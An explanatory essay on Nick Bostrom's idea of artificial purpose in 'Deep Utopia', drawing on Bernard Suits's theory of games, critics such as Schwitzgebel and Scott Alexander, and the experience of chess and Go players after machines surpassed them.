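# Artificial purpose in Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia

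## Why purpose becomes a problem when human effort is not needed

Artificial purpose is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a goal that people adopt for the sake of pursuing it, as golfers and mountaineers already do. Bostrom discusses it in *Deep Utopia: Life and Meaning in a Solved World*, which Ideapress published in March 2024. The book is about a future in which artificial intelligence (AI) has made human effort unnecessary. Bostrom thinks artificial purpose is one of several things that could still fill people's lives.

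Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University from 2005 until it closed in April 2024. His best-known book, *Superintelligence* (2014), is about how advanced AI could go badly wrong. On his page for *Deep Utopia* (2024), he instead asks the reader to suppose that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well, so that human labour becomes obsolete and human nature "fully malleable". In an interview with the podcast host Spencer Greenberg, *The path to utopia* (2024), he named three large obstacles to reaching that point: getting AI to do what people want, keeping people from misusing it, and treating digital minds rightly. He said the book "just brackets all of that" to reach the question "What then?"

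*Deep Utopia* takes an unusual form for a work of philosophy. In his review, Matthew Hammerton (2024) describes a week of fictional lectures by an older Bostrom, with one chapter for each day. Students interrupt, the power goes out, a dean cuts a lecture short, and three friends who have gatecrashed the series discuss it afterwards at the public baths. Handouts and allegorical stories are interspersed throughout. Bostrom told Greenberg that the book does not argue for a thesis. He wants readers to think the questions through for themselves, and he hopes that any group that one day has to deliberate about humanity's future will read it first. This approach can make his verdicts hard to pin down. Hammerton finds him optimistic overall, but hedging on several key questions.

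### From plenty to plasticity

Medieval peasants dreamed of the Land of Cockaigne, where the walls were made of sausages and the sky rained cheese, as Cuthbertson recalls in *AI and the meaning of life*. People with full refrigerators now have more or less what those peasants dreamed of, but few of them think they live in utopia. Bostrom therefore sorts utopias by how much of the human condition they would change. In *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, Smith lists them in order, starting with utopias of government and culture, such as a feminist or a Marxist one, in which people arrange society better. The four after that depend increasingly on technology.

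In a post-scarcity utopia goods are abundant, although people still have to work to put resources to use. The name is a little loose, because some things would stay scarce. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* points out that land would still be finite, and that housing could absorb much of the new wealth, as it does in rich countries now. People have also kept working as they have grown richer. Almost a century ago the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that his wealthy descendants would work 15 hours a week, but average hours in the rich world have fallen only from more than 60 in the late nineteenth century to fewer than 40. Bostrom told Greenberg that "greed has triumphed over sloth", meaning that people took most of the gain as consumption rather than leisure.

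In a post-work utopia, machines do nearly everything that anyone would pay for, and do it better and more cheaply than people, so few human jobs remain. In an interview with Johnathan Bi, *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom suggested that people might still want a human priest, prostitute or politician even if a machine could match every function. According to Chace's account of the book, some customers may also insist on a conscious practitioner, but this protects human workers only until there are conscious machines.

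In a post-instrumental utopia, effort also loses nearly all its practical use outside work. Smith gives the example of Bill Gates, who doesn't need to work but still has to brush his teeth. There, his teeth would be clean before he noticed. The last step is a plastic utopia, in which people can reshape almost anything at will, including their own bodies and minds. Bostrom calls this power over oneself "autopotency", which *New Book Summary*, from the site ToSummarise, defines as the ability to modify one's own internal states. He uses "solved world" more broadly, for a world in which technology can take care of practical problems without human effort.

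### Why hobbies are not enough

Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy". He takes it seriously but thinks it "relatively superficial" (quoted by Hammerton), because societies could address it reasonably well by building a leisure culture and raising people to enjoy the arts, sport, nature, food and conversation. Children and retired people already live without jobs, and hardly anyone regards them as failures. Peter McCluskey highlights this point in a blog review, Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024).

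Leisure can replace work as a source of purpose because it still requires effort. A retired accountant who wants to be fit has to go to the gym, and if she wants to read Dante in Italian, she has to learn Italian. Bostrom uses the term "deep redundancy" for the condition in which even this effort is no longer needed.

Technology could remove the need to exercise more easily, and sooner, than the need to study. Hammerton reports that in the book Bostrom imagines nanobots that condition the body during sleep. People may still go to the gym, but no longer to get fit. Bostrom explained to Bi that, to download a skill, a machine would have to read the present state of the brain's synapses, perhaps trillions of them, and interpret what they encode. It would then have to work out how to add the new knowledge without damaging the old or changing the personality too much, and finally alter the synapses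 physically. He regards this as a job for mature superintelligence and recommends reading, thinking and talking until then. But he thinks it could be done, and after that nobody would need to study in order to know something.

Bostrom argues that even parenting, which looks like a better refuge for purpose, could become unnecessary. In a passage that Cuthbertson quotes, he writes that a superintelligent AI could build a perfect substitute parent, so that you might be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting". Chace adds, drawing on the book, that even if parents kept the role, raising children could occupy only a small part of a very long life. In 2025, however, Bostrom agreed with Bi that relationships are among the likelier places for purpose to survive. A robot might do everything better than the mother it replaced, and something of value might still be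 lost because the bond between two particular people would not continue. This argument preserves a purpose in the relationship itself, but it does not show that a child would need a human being to change nappies, help with homework or soothe bedtime worries.

In all three cases, people misjudge why they do things. Ginevra Davis, in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, reports Bostrom's finding that many activities we consider intrinsically valuable have a large instrumental component and lose their appeal without it. Telling the deeply redundant to take up a hobby is therefore not an adequate answer, since the hobby's appeal may have depended on a need that no longer exists.

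### What a shortcut takes away

Some people think a life without purpose is diminished. As a working definition, Bostrom told Greenberg that a purpose is something worthwhile that takes a person effort over some time to achieve and draws on their different capabilities.

A technological shortcut doesn't make the goal less worthwhile. Health is as valuable as it was before nanobots could provide it, and so is knowing Italian. But the shortcut makes effort unnecessary. If a person can have the result on request, she doesn't need stamina or memory to get it. She can still exert herself, but her effort makes no difference to whether she gets what she wanted.

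Bostrom suspects that people rely on the pressure of practical necessities, such as paying the rent, more than they know. He compares these necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them shape. Every human being so far has lived with such necessities, and he wonders what would become of the soul without them.

Bostrom says that inhabitants of a plastic world could edit out the distress. Chace reports that the book distinguishes boredom, which people could abolish by altering their brains, from boringness, which they could not. A character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* has rewired himself to delight in carving furniture legs, and he is not bored even after carving hundreds of thousands of them, but his life is still boring. The worry about purpose has the same structure, because it concerns whether anything in fact requires a person's effort,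 which does not depend on whether the person is content.

### Five defences against futility

Bostrom's reply, in the phrase that Cuthbertson takes from the book, consists of "five rings of defence". In order, they are:

1. Pleasure, or hedonic valence, meaning how good an experience feels. Bostrom told Greenberg that people sniff at it too readily and that it might be the most important single item.
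2. Experience texture, or what the experience contains besides the pleasure, such as beauty contemplated or a truth understood.
3. Autotelic activity, which people value for itself and not for its result. Smith mentions birdwatching, sandcastles and witty banter.
4. Artificial purpose, a goal that people take on for the sake of pursuing it, like the summit of Everest.
5. Sociocultural entanglement, the ties to people, traditions and communities that can require a person's own action, as when somebody makes a gift by hand.

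Bostrom's list is cumulative. He starts with raw pleasure, grants that a "pleasure blob" on a mattress is an unattractive ideal, and adds to it. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, reads the sequence as answers to people with increasingly strict standards for what counts as cheating. Someone who objects only to artificially induced bliss can spend eternity on great art. Someone who wants more than contemplation can have the life of a stereotypical British aristocrat, with tea, a newspaper and a walk with the dog. Such pleasures renew themselves, and Alexander quotes the book's passage on the 162,330th cup of tea, which may be worth no less than one drunk a century earlier.

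Tea and dog-walking are autotelic, and they show what artificial purpose adds. Nobody fails at a cup of tea. The drinker is active, after a fashion, and has reason to be, but there is no result that she is struggling towards and might miss. A climber on Everest has one. She has to keep going for weeks, she needs strength and judgement, and she may have to turn back. In terms of Bostrom's working sense of purpose, the goal restores the requirement of effort that shortcuts had removed. It can do so only if the climber does not count a helicopter ride as success, and so the limits on permissible means have to belong to the goal itself. (There is overlap between the two defences, since a game can be autotelic as well. The difference lies in having something to achieve.)

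A person can regard reaching the summit as a pretend need and want a reason to act that nobody has made up. Bostrom looks for such reasons mainly in ties to other people, which make up his last defence.

### Would the world ever feel solved?

All of this assumes that a solved world is possible, which several of Bostrom's readers doubt. Chace expects every solved problem to reveal new ones, as in the past. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* on Overcoming Bias, thinks it quite unlikely that creatures like us would stay rich, at peace and in full control for long in a world full of far more capable beings.

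The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes the most developed objection in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025). He observes that evolution requires only different rates of reproduction and heritable traits that affect them. The first AI system that can copy itself and bind its descendants to a stable architecture will found a lineage. If its descendants multiply faster than they die, their number grows exponentially, and as lineages branch they compete. Beings with no interest in reproducing also have to compete, because they need some of the same resources.

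Those resources are finite even on very generous assumptions. Schwitzgebel supposes that our descendants can use 99.99% of the energy in a region that expands at 99.99% of the speed of light. Even so, the volume within reach grows roughly with the cube of time, *t*³, whereas a population with a constant growth rate *r* grows as *e*^(*rt*), which eventually overtakes any cube. If a lineage doubles every hundred years, then between its thousandth and two-thousandth years the reachable volume increases eightfold and the population about a thousandfold. Anyone who then wanted to turn a mountain into candy, to use Schwitzgebel's example, would find that ten thousand other superintelligences had different plans for it. Such a world would not feel solved, and its inhabitants would have plenty to strive for.

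Schwitzgebel notes that the competition need not be hostile, because evolution often rewards cooperation, and that some futures may contain no competition to reproduce. He guesses that those futures would be unstable, since a single fast-breeding lineage would be enough to restart it.

That guess is central, and Bostrom has seen the difficulty. According to Smith, he argues that population growth could undo widespread luxury, and that only control across national borders could prevent this. How such control would work is less clear. McCluskey doesn't think the population argument is a strong one against utopia, but he complains in Bayesian Investor that Bostrom offers too little analysis for readers to guess whether there is a good answer to it. Bostrom told Greenberg that technologies developed after advanced AI arrives might make coordination easier. If they do, a world that polices its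 own replicators could stay solved. So far, neither side has given much support for its expectations.

Even if Schwitzgebel is right, it does not follow that human effort would become useful again. The competitors he describes are superintelligences, and they would have many purposes. A human with land to defend against them would do best to leave the defence to a machine. She would be less secure than in Bostrom's utopia, and her effort would still not be needed.

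Bostrom concedes that no amount of growth can supply everyone with positional goods, which are goods whose value depends on having more or better than others. If two billionaires each want the world's largest yacht, and one owns a 200-metre yacht while the other builds one of 210 metres, the first must add another 20 metres to regain the lead. Bostrom therefore told Greenberg that a solved world would not satisfy all preferences, and that some people's appetites may have no limit. But wanting a longer yacht gives a billionaire a reason to work only if his work would help him get it. If AI does everything better and at lower cost, no one has any use for his labour, and the result is close to full unemployment even though everyone still wants more.

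Schwitzgebel thinks Bostrom discusses but underplays positional goods and the related wish for control over others. The criticism has some merit. The Economist cites the economist Fred Hirsch, who argued in 1977 that as people become richer, a growing share of what they want is positional. If so, rivalry could take up more of life in utopia than it does now. Bostrom responds that some of this rivalry is a coordination failure, which people would do well to agree to stop.

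Winning a chess tournament, like owning a yacht, can give a person something that others cannot have at the same time, but she cannot win by handing the work to a machine. Human effort still decides who wins because the players have agreed to keep computers out. Interest in chess has grown since the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

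## How to build a goal that machines cannot achieve for you

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that every game depends on ruling something out, as chess tournaments rule out computers. His book *The Grasshopper: Games, Life and Utopia* (1978) is a Socratic dialogue whose hero is the grasshopper of Aesop's fable, who plays all summer instead of working like the ant and has nothing to eat in winter. Suits sides with the grasshopper. His short definition of playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

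Ludwig Wittgenstein used games as his main example of things that share no common definition, only a family resemblance. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, in his half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*, thinks Suits proved Wittgenstein wrong.

### The four parts of a game

Suits's longer definition, in *The Elements of Sport* (1973), has four parts. The first is a goal that anyone can describe without mentioning the game, such as a golf ball in a cup. He calls it the prelusory goal, from the Latin *ludus*, a game. The second is the means that players may use to reach it, which in football include the feet and the head but not the hands. The third is the constitutive rules, which set these limits and always forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones. As Suits remarks, shooting a boxer through the head would be an extremely effective way to put him down for a count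 of ten, but it would not win the match. The fourth is the lusory attitude, which means that players accept the rules just so that the activity can take place.

If games did not require the lusory attitude, a good deal of hardship would count as play. Hurka imagines a farmer who harvests his field by hand because he can't afford the machine he would much rather use. The farmer pursues a goal by inefficient means, but he is not playing a game.

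Suits illustrates the attitude with a conversation from the book, reprinted in Broadview Press' *Philosophizing About Games*. Smith wants to travel from A to C to hear a concert, and he is annoyed to learn of a rule against going through B, the quickest way. Jones is also going to C, but he wants to keep the rule. Being at C hardly interests him. He wants "to get from A to C without going through B", and to do it before Robinson does, because he is in a race that Smith has wandered into. If a driver offered both men a lift through B, accepting it would get Smith to his concert but defeat Jones's purpose.

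The games scholar Jesper Juul objected that a foot race could let runners cut across the infield, and then the rules would not forbid the efficient route. Mitchell, in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, replies that this would just be a shorter race with its own prohibitions, such as one against bicycles. The reply is stronger in a solved world, where machines offer a more efficient way to almost any result, so anyone who insists on doing a thing herself has already given up the most efficient means.

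### The carpenter in utopia

Suits used his definition to argue that playing games is the supreme intrinsic good. He imagines a future in which technology provides for everyone's needs, so that people no longer have to do anything as a means to something else. In Mitchell's summary, they travel, talk and lie on beaches until they tire of it, and then they turn to games. They also make games of their ancestors' jobs. One character could order his houses by telepathy but builds them by carpentry, because carpentry takes more skill. Others do science for its own sake. Suits bases his conclusion on the claim that games would be everybody's main pursuit in this future.

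Hurka admires the book but rejects this conclusion, since he thinks many other states and activities have comparable value. Suits's own dialogue partly supports Hurka. When Smith says he wants to hear the concert because he likes concerts, Jones calls this one of the best reasons there is. It would be just as good a reason in utopia, and listening to a concert is not a game. Also, even if people with no unmet needs did spend most of their time on games, that might only mean the other things worth doing had run out.

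The carpenter example at least shows that a person can keep a task after the need for it disappears. The carpenter does so simply by declining the easy way of getting a house, and he could keep declining it however easy it became.

### Bostrom's procedure

Bostrom's artificial purposes have the same structure as Suits's games, and he too explains them with golf. The procedure he described to Greenberg has four steps:

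1. Choose an outcome. It can be arbitrary, like getting a ball into a sequence of 18 holes.
2. Write the permitted means into the goal. In golf the player may move the ball only with a club, which Bostrom calls a "little inconvenient implement".
3. Adopt the goal.
4. Pursue it. The goal has now made an activity possible that did not exist before.

The second step protects the goal from machines. Suppose a person's goal is "*O* happens", where *O* is some outcome. She can delegate this goal, because anything that brings *O* about achieves it, including a machine that acts while she sleeps. Now suppose her goal is "*O*, reached by me using only means in *M*", where *M* is a set of permitted means. If a machine brings *O* about without her, she has not reached *O* herself, so her goal remains unachieved, however capable the machine is.

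Both halves of the longer goal are necessary. A robot with a club could achieve "*O*, using only a golf club", and she could achieve "*O*, reached by me" by carrying the ball to the hole. *M* must also exclude giving orders to machines. Otherwise she could tell a robot to play the round and claim that she had won, as racehorse owners do.

Preparation is a harder case. If a brain edit gave the golfer a champion's swing overnight, she would still be hitting the ball herself with a club. She can decide whether this counts, but if she wants the years of practice as well as the round, she has to include them in the goal.

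### Eighteen holes in ninety strokes

Bostrom's version of golf has no limit on strokes. Suppose that a player adds one and sets out to complete 18 holes in at most 90 strokes, an average of five a hole. There are several ways for 18 balls to end up in 18 holes:

| What happens | Balls holed | Her strokes | Goal: "18 balls holed" | Goal: "18 balls holed by me, with a club, in at most 90 strokes" |
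|---|---|---|---|---|
| She places the ball in each hole by hand | 18 | 0 | Achieved | Not achieved |
| A robot plays 18 holes in one | 18 | 0 | Achieved | Not achieved |
| She plays and needs 91 strokes | 18 | 91 | Achieved | Not achieved |
| She plays and needs 88 strokes | 18 | 88 | Achieved | Achieved |

A player who puts the balls in the holes by hand stays within the limit of 90 strokes, but she fails because she must use a club. On Suits's account she has not played golf at all, since anyone who breaks a constitutive rule has stopped playing. A player who scores 91 has played golf and missed her target by one stroke. The restriction to a club therefore creates the activity, and the limit of 90 determines how hard it is.

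Suits would describe the example slightly differently. He distinguishes getting the ball in the hole from winning, which he calls the lusory goal, and only winning requires following the rules. Bostrom's goal, once it includes the means, corresponds to winning.

The two philosophers differ more seriously about how much games can contribute to utopia. Suits makes them its main occupation, whereas artificial purpose is only one of Bostrom's five defences. Bostrom also expects more of a purpose than Suits expects of a game. Hurka points out that rock, paper, scissors satisfies Suits's definition, because the rules forbid the easy way to win, which is to wait and see what the opponent throws. But a throw is over in a second and takes hardly any skill, so it is not a purpose in Bostrom's working sense. Golf comes closer, because a player has to drive the ball far and straight, get out of bunkers,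 putt, and decide which risks to take.

### Who sets the goal, and how hard it should be

A goal can be entirely private. Suits claimed to have perfected a game he called Sweat-Bead, which he made up for his own amusement and played in meetings with a senior official at his university. When the official was angry, a drop of sweat would form on his forehead, roll down his nose and fall. Suits aimed to produce three such drops within fifteen minutes, without threatening the man or insulting his reputation. The game meets every requirement of the definition.

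He conceded that Sweat-Bead was not a sport. It would need a wide following and some stability, with coaches, critics and record keepers, to become one. Most people who take up golf or chess adopt a goal that a group worked out long before they were born. They have less say in the rules, but they get opponents, teachers and a standard for judging how well they play.

AI could also set the goal. Hammerton reports from *Deep Utopia* that AI could design engaging tasks and challenges that use people's enhanced capabilities. A machine can invent a goal that machines cannot achieve for me, because "reached by me" requires only that I reach the goal, whoever thought of it. Only someone who most enjoyed inventing games would lose out, and she could make inventing them her goal.

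Designing a good challenge is difficult in itself. Suits describes the inventor of a game, whom he calls a gamewright, as drawing a line between permitted and forbidden means. The game becomes too easy if the line is too loose, and there is no game left if the rules forbid nothing. If the line is too tight, nobody can play, as in Suits's example of a race in which runners must stay on the track but the finish line is some distance away from it. Mitchell quotes a passage from *The Grasshopper* in which Suits says that drawing these lines skilfully is "the very essence of the gamewright's craft".

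The right limit depends on the player. Most beginners could not finish a round in 90 strokes, while a professional would do so easily. A woman who usually scores between 88 and 100 will sometimes meet a limit of 90 and often miss it. Suits notes that people learning a difficult game often agree to relax the rules for a while. In a plastic world, the rules would also have to be tightened, because a player who had improved her eyesight and coordination would soon find 90 too easy. An AI that knew her abilities well could keep adjusting the limit, much as golf's handicap system already adjusts for differences in skill.

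### Where the motive comes from

A person who has written down a goal may still not care about it. Suits uses the word "triflers" for people who follow the rules of a game without trying to achieve its goal. A golfer who hits a ball around the course without caring where it lands may be following the rules, but has no purpose.

Today a player's motive can come from outside the game. Hurka describes a professional who has no interest in golf for itself and plays only for the money. He still counts as playing under Suits's definition, because he accepts the rules in order to play. In a solved world he would have little use for the prize money and would need another reason to care about his score.

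In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explains how a person can decide to care about a goal, which may sound like talking herself into wanting something she knows to be worthless. The book builds on Suits, and according to Hurka's *How Much Are Games Like Art* (2022), it finds much of the value of play in aesthetic experiences, above all the experience of one's own agency. Nguyen distinguishes achievement play, in which people play because they value winning, from striving play, in which they take on the desire to win for the sake of the struggle. A striving player really tries to win during the game, but once it ends she can drop the desire, and she may not mind much if she lost.

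Suits had already distinguished the aims that striving play connects. He wrote that a long-distance runner could truthfully give three purposes: to take part in the race, to win it, or to cross the line ahead of the others. A striving player cares most about taking part, and she wants to win because nobody can take full part in a race without trying to win.

Nguyen supports the idea with what he calls stupid games, such as Twister. The funniest moment in Twister is when everyone collapses in a heap, but it is funny only if the players were trying to stay up. So the players must want to succeed, even though success is not why they play. In the same way, the golfer in utopia can want to get the ball in the hole throughout a four-hour game while knowing that nobody needs it there.

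Another person can also supply the motive. Bostrom told Greenberg that someone could give a friend a purpose by coming to prefer that she do a certain thing herself, or by arranging to be happier if she does. If she cares about him, she has a reason to act that she did not invent. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes a drastic version in which one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, and alters his own brain if he can't keep the pledge otherwise. Alexander finds this a little gimmicky and suggests playing in a competition that one's community cares about, such as the World Cup, as a more natural equivalent. Bostrom calls the bare two-person case "a bit hokey", but thinks subtler forms of it are common. He counts the resulting purpose as real, not artificial, even if someone set it up deliberately.

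In a plastic world, a person could also change her own motivation directly so that she wants to break 90 at golf. She would have to specify the desire as carefully as the goal. If she made herself want only to get 18 balls into 18 holes, she would be in Smith's position, and the rule against using her hands would be a nuisance. She needs Jones's desire, which includes the restriction.

She would also have to decide how strong to make it. Suits describes a racing driver, Mario, who sees a child crawling on the track during a race whose rules disqualify any car that leaves the track. Mario runs over the child and finishes the race. Many people would say that racing is no longer a game for him. Suits disagrees, because Mario has kept every rule and a person's willingness to do anything to go on playing "does not destroy the game, even though it may destroy the person". A golfer who edited herself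 to care about her score above everything else would still have an artificial purpose by every test so far, but she would be dangerous to anyone who walked across the green.

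## What can make a self-imposed goal fail

A golfer with a more ordinary attachment to her score can fail in the opposite way, by giving up. If it starts to rain at the twelfth hole, she can go home without any bad consequences. People drop hobbies today as well, but those who carry on often have a reason outside the hobby, such as a doctor's warning. In a solved world, most of those reasons disappear. Someone with this weakness would abandon one project after another, or raise her limit from 90 strokes to 95 whenever a round goes badly.

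She could edit her motivation so that the desire lasts, but she might end up like Suits's racing driver. Or she could join a team or promise a friend that she will finish. A promise is harder to break than a resolution, but the friend can release her from it, and a kind friend probably would if she were miserable.

### The climber who begs for rescue

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander raises a further difficulty for mountaineers. Suppose a woman thinks that climbing Everest would not count unless she could die on the way. If she falls into a crevasse in a solved world, she can ask nanobots to take her back to bed. Her goal excludes such help, so accepting it would not achieve the goal. But because the help is available, she was never in danger, and danger was part of what she wanted.

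Bostrom briefly mentions a remedy, zones where utopia is suspended. No nanobots work there, and anyone who dies stays dead. Alexander likes this idea more than anything else in the book, but he asks what should happen if a climber dying in a crevasse shouts that she regrets her choice and wants to be saved. She could agree on a safe word beforehand, but then she would risk only accidents that kill her before she can say it. Without a safe word she would face the full danger, but somebody might have to hear her beg for help and do nothing.

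One reason to leave the climber in the crevasse is that she knew the terms when she gave up the right to rescue. Another is that if rescuers make an exception for her, later climbers will expect one too, so the zone will no longer offer anyone a real risk. But her plea is the best evidence of what she wants now, and she gave up that right before she had any experience of lying in a crevasse.

Very long lives strengthen the case for saving a climber. Suppose one climber in a hundred dies. A woman with 50 years left gives up half a year of expected life by making the climb. If she would otherwise live for a billion years, she gives up ten million years. Alexander leaves open whether the law should allow zones without a safe word. He adds that politics might be a source of meaning in utopia, because questions like this one would remain.

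Commenters on the Astral Codex Ten review pointed to Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, set in a rich society run by machine minds. Nearly all its citizens keep a backup of themselves and wake in a new body if they die. A few keep no backup, including people who surf on lava in *Look to Windward*. The novels are fiction, so they aren't evidence of how many people would want such a life.

Alexander also imagines a milder utopian equivalent of the Amish, who would do heavy farm work and go hungry if the corn failed. Hunger is a real stake, and unlike death it leaves a person able to change her mind. But if she can go home as soon as she is hungry, she never needed the harvest, and she is again relying on her own resolve.

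### Results that everyone knows in advance

How much a weightlifter can lift depends on her biology and her training. Alexander thinks the sport is exciting because nobody fully understands either, so an unknown may turn out to have a rare gift or discover a better way to train. He then supposes that scientists have worked out both, and that a lifter can enter her genes and training plan into a computer that predicts without error how much she will lift after one year and after two. Only a few people, with genes in the 99.999th percentile, would compete, and one would lose the gold medal to another because they missed a training session for their mother's funeral.

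The computer's forecast in this story is conditional on the training. A woman who learns that a year of perfect training would let her lift 100 kilograms still has to train for a year to do it. But the forecast removes her hope of doing better than expected, and a contest between two such lifters would test only whether each had done the training. The objection therefore counts more against competitive sport than against private goals.

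She could refuse to look at the forecast, but her rivals and anyone betting on the result would look. Alexander considers a zone of more thorough ignorance, where nobody understands genetics or training and everyone has a randomly selected biological body. People who entered would have to give up knowledge they already had.

Team games would be harder to predict. Alexander imagines a model that gives the Boston Red Sox a 78.6% chance of winning a baseball game, because it cannot predict random gusts of wind. The Red Sox would then lose about one game in five, which leaves some suspense. Most of that suspense would disappear over a best-of-seven series, which they would win about 96% of the time if the games are independent and the odds are the same in each.

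Organisers could add more chance, but the more luck decides the result, the less the players' effort affects it. A lottery, for example, is perfectly unpredictable but gives players nothing to strive for.

### Bodies built to win

In a plastic world athletes could also redesign themselves. Alexander writes that if everyone has a robot body, the richest person buys the best one and wins. Even without robots, parents who wanted a star athlete could find out exactly whom to marry for the right genes, and other people's children would have no chance. He thinks fair sport would need a "Luddite surveillance state", and even this would not be enough, because nobody could say what an unfair advantage was and sporting talent would mostly be skill at arguing over the definition.

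Organisers could give every competitor the same body, as some racing series give every driver the same car. The competitors' minds would still differ, but in a plastic world people can alter those too, so organisers would also have to standardise reaction times, memory, and perhaps the willingness to train. If they standardised everything, only luck would separate the players. They would have to choose which differences to leave, which would raise Alexander's question again.

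Assigning bodies at random avoids some of this. Some players would get better bodies than others, but nobody could buy a better one, and everyone would have the same chance of getting one. However, players would have to compete in bodies they did not choose, and somebody would have to check for tampering.

A sports league's checks would be far less intrusive than near-total monitoring of society, since the league has to inspect only the people who have asked to play. Bostrom discussed near-total monitoring with Greenberg as a way to control dangerous technology. He compared a transparent society to a small village where people know what their neighbours have said and done, and thought this could have attractions. His gut sympathy was with individuals who defy the state, but he called himself agnostic about which would be better.

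Alexander is probably right that no natural line would separate talent from unfair advantage, but games don't need one. Golfers accept an arbitrary rule about clubs because it makes golf possible, and they could accept one about muscles for the same reason, as long as they can tell who has broken it. A private goal avoids most of the difficulty, because a woman who wants to score under 90 loses nothing when a stranger with a better body scores 60.

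### A century as Napoleon

The most drastic remedy Alexander considers would address the problems of rescue, prediction and fairness together. A utopian enters a simulation with little or no memory of her earlier life, is born on Corsica in 1769, and spends a century as Napoleon. She doesn't call for help because she doesn't know any exists. The designers could omit the dull stretches, as well as the Russian campaign if the player hates the cold. Alexander suggests that people might look for a balance between comfort and struggle, or move back and forth between levels of utopia.

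Living as Napoleon in a simulation, with her own memories removed, would give a person plenty to strive for, but it is doubtful whether this rescues artificial purpose. A player in Suits's sense accepts rules so that she can play. The simulated Napoleon accepts no such rules, because he believes he really has to win at Austerlitz. He mistakenly believes his purposes are natural. If the person kept her memories, she would be playing a game again and could ask to leave it.

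She also cannot withdraw her consent while she is inside. Her position is worse than the climber's, because the climber knows what she agreed to. Alexander notes that eighteenth-century France was full of starving peasants and smallpox victims. If the simulated peasants are conscious, they suffer so that she can be Napoleon, and if nobody else there is conscious, she spends a century alone. She might also be ashamed afterwards. Alexander asks readers to imagine waking from a simulation of nineteenth-century America and learning that they had owned slaves and never questioned it.

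### Running out of challenges

Over a very long life, a person might succeed at everything she wanted to try. The golfer can keep lowering her limit, but nobody can complete 18 holes in fewer than 18 strokes. If she starts at 90 and improves by one stroke a century, she will reach 18 after 7,200 years, a short time in a life of a billion years.

She could then take up another game. Alexander summarises Bostrom's discussion of a similar problem about art. Machines could produce new works faster than anybody could appreciate them, but the number of possible works worth appreciating may be limited, and Bostrom is unsure whether people would exhaust them. He suggests that whenever people ran out, they could adjust their sense of what is interesting to notice ever finer differences. He admits that novelty declines even in a life of normal length, and says that his lectures will probably interest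 his students less than the toy xylophone they were given when they turned one.

Bostrom compares a life that can develop no further to a kaleidoscope, whose patterns keep changing under fixed rules. It has sameness at one level but "inexhaustible richness and novelty at other levels". Go is a good example. Each of the 361 points on the board can hold a black stone, a white stone or nothing, which gives 3^361, or roughly 10^172, arrangements, although the rules forbid most of them. Someone who played a game every hour for a billion years would play fewer than 10^13 games. She would not run out of positions, but she might stop caring about the differences between them. Editing herself to care again would cure her boredom, but her life might still be boring, because Bostrom distinguishes feeling bored from having a boring life.

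Bostrom's renewable cup of tea offers a better defence, because its value does not depend on novelty. Many people play the same sport every week for decades and look forward to it each time. For them, a challenge has to be hard enough today, but it does not have to be new. No one knows whether a person could keep this up for ten thousand years.

### Chess and Go after the machines won

Chess and Go players already live with machines they cannot beat. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, and in 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one.

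People still play chess. *Chess is booming* (Averre, 2026) reports that Chess.com had 35 million registered accounts in June 2020 and now has more than 277 million. Its users played almost 2.8 billion games in the third quarter of 2026, or about 30 million a day. Over-the-board chess is also doing well, at least in Britain. *Record-breaking British Chess Championships set to begin in Coventry* (ChessBase, 2026) reports that more than 1,700 people entered the championships in the summer of 2026, the most in 122 years.

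Averre attributes the boom to the pandemic, the Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit* and smartphones. Some of the accounts must be duplicates or long abandoned. The figures still show that a game can grow more than twenty years after a machine beat its world champion, though they aren't evidence that superhuman programs draw people to chess.

Chess programs have changed how people play. Burke (2026) points out in *What if Everything Goes Right?* that top players now have to study computer moves in detail, and he describes professional chess as largely a matter of imitating a machine well. Programs have also changed how people cheat. In 1997, Kasparov suspected that a human grandmaster was secretly helping Deep Blue. Cheats now get secret help from computers, so even a rule as simple as "no computers" takes some policing.

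Lee retired from Go in 2019, at 36. He said that even if he became number one through frantic effort, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019). Gizmodo gives a second reason, his dispute with the Korea Baduk Association over its use of membership fees. In 2024 he told the New York Times that losing to AI had meant, in a sense, that his "entire world was collapsing". He had seen Go as an art form and an extension of his personality, according to The Decoder's *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling with AI*. He also said in the New York Times interview that people's awe for originality had largely vanished since AI appeared, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*, which adds that he had stopped enjoying the game.

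If Lee's goal was to be the best Go player, a machine could stop him from achieving it, because the goal doesn't exclude machines. He could still have tried to be the best human player, but evidently he did not want that enough. A goal worded to exclude machines can still fail if the person stops caring enough to pursue it.

Others have kept the human goal. Korea had 456 professional players in December 2025, according to Han, a reporter for the Korean newspaper Financial News. One of the newest, Yu Ha-jun, had qualified at nine and a half, breaking a 63-year-old record. He hopes to become a fighter like Shin Jin-seo, Korea's top player. Yu was born three months after AlphaGo beat Lee, so the strongest Go player has been a machine all his life. He is only one boy, but his ambition suggests that Lee's disappointment may come partly from remembering being on top.

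Players have access to the same programs, but Lee said in a July 2026 lecture that AI had widened the gap in skill because the strongest players make better use of it, the newspaper 서울신문 (Seoul Shinmun) reported in *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌* (2026).

A handicap can restore some suspense even to a match against a machine. In July 2026 Shin beat KataGo, a leading Go program, by two games to one with a head start of two stones. According to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), the head start gave him an estimated 99% chance of winning at the start of the deciding game. Yet most people in the Go world had expected him to lose the match, because KataGo had easily beaten other professionals who had the same advantage. The estimate was presumably based on nearly perfect play from then on, which Shin still had to produce himself.

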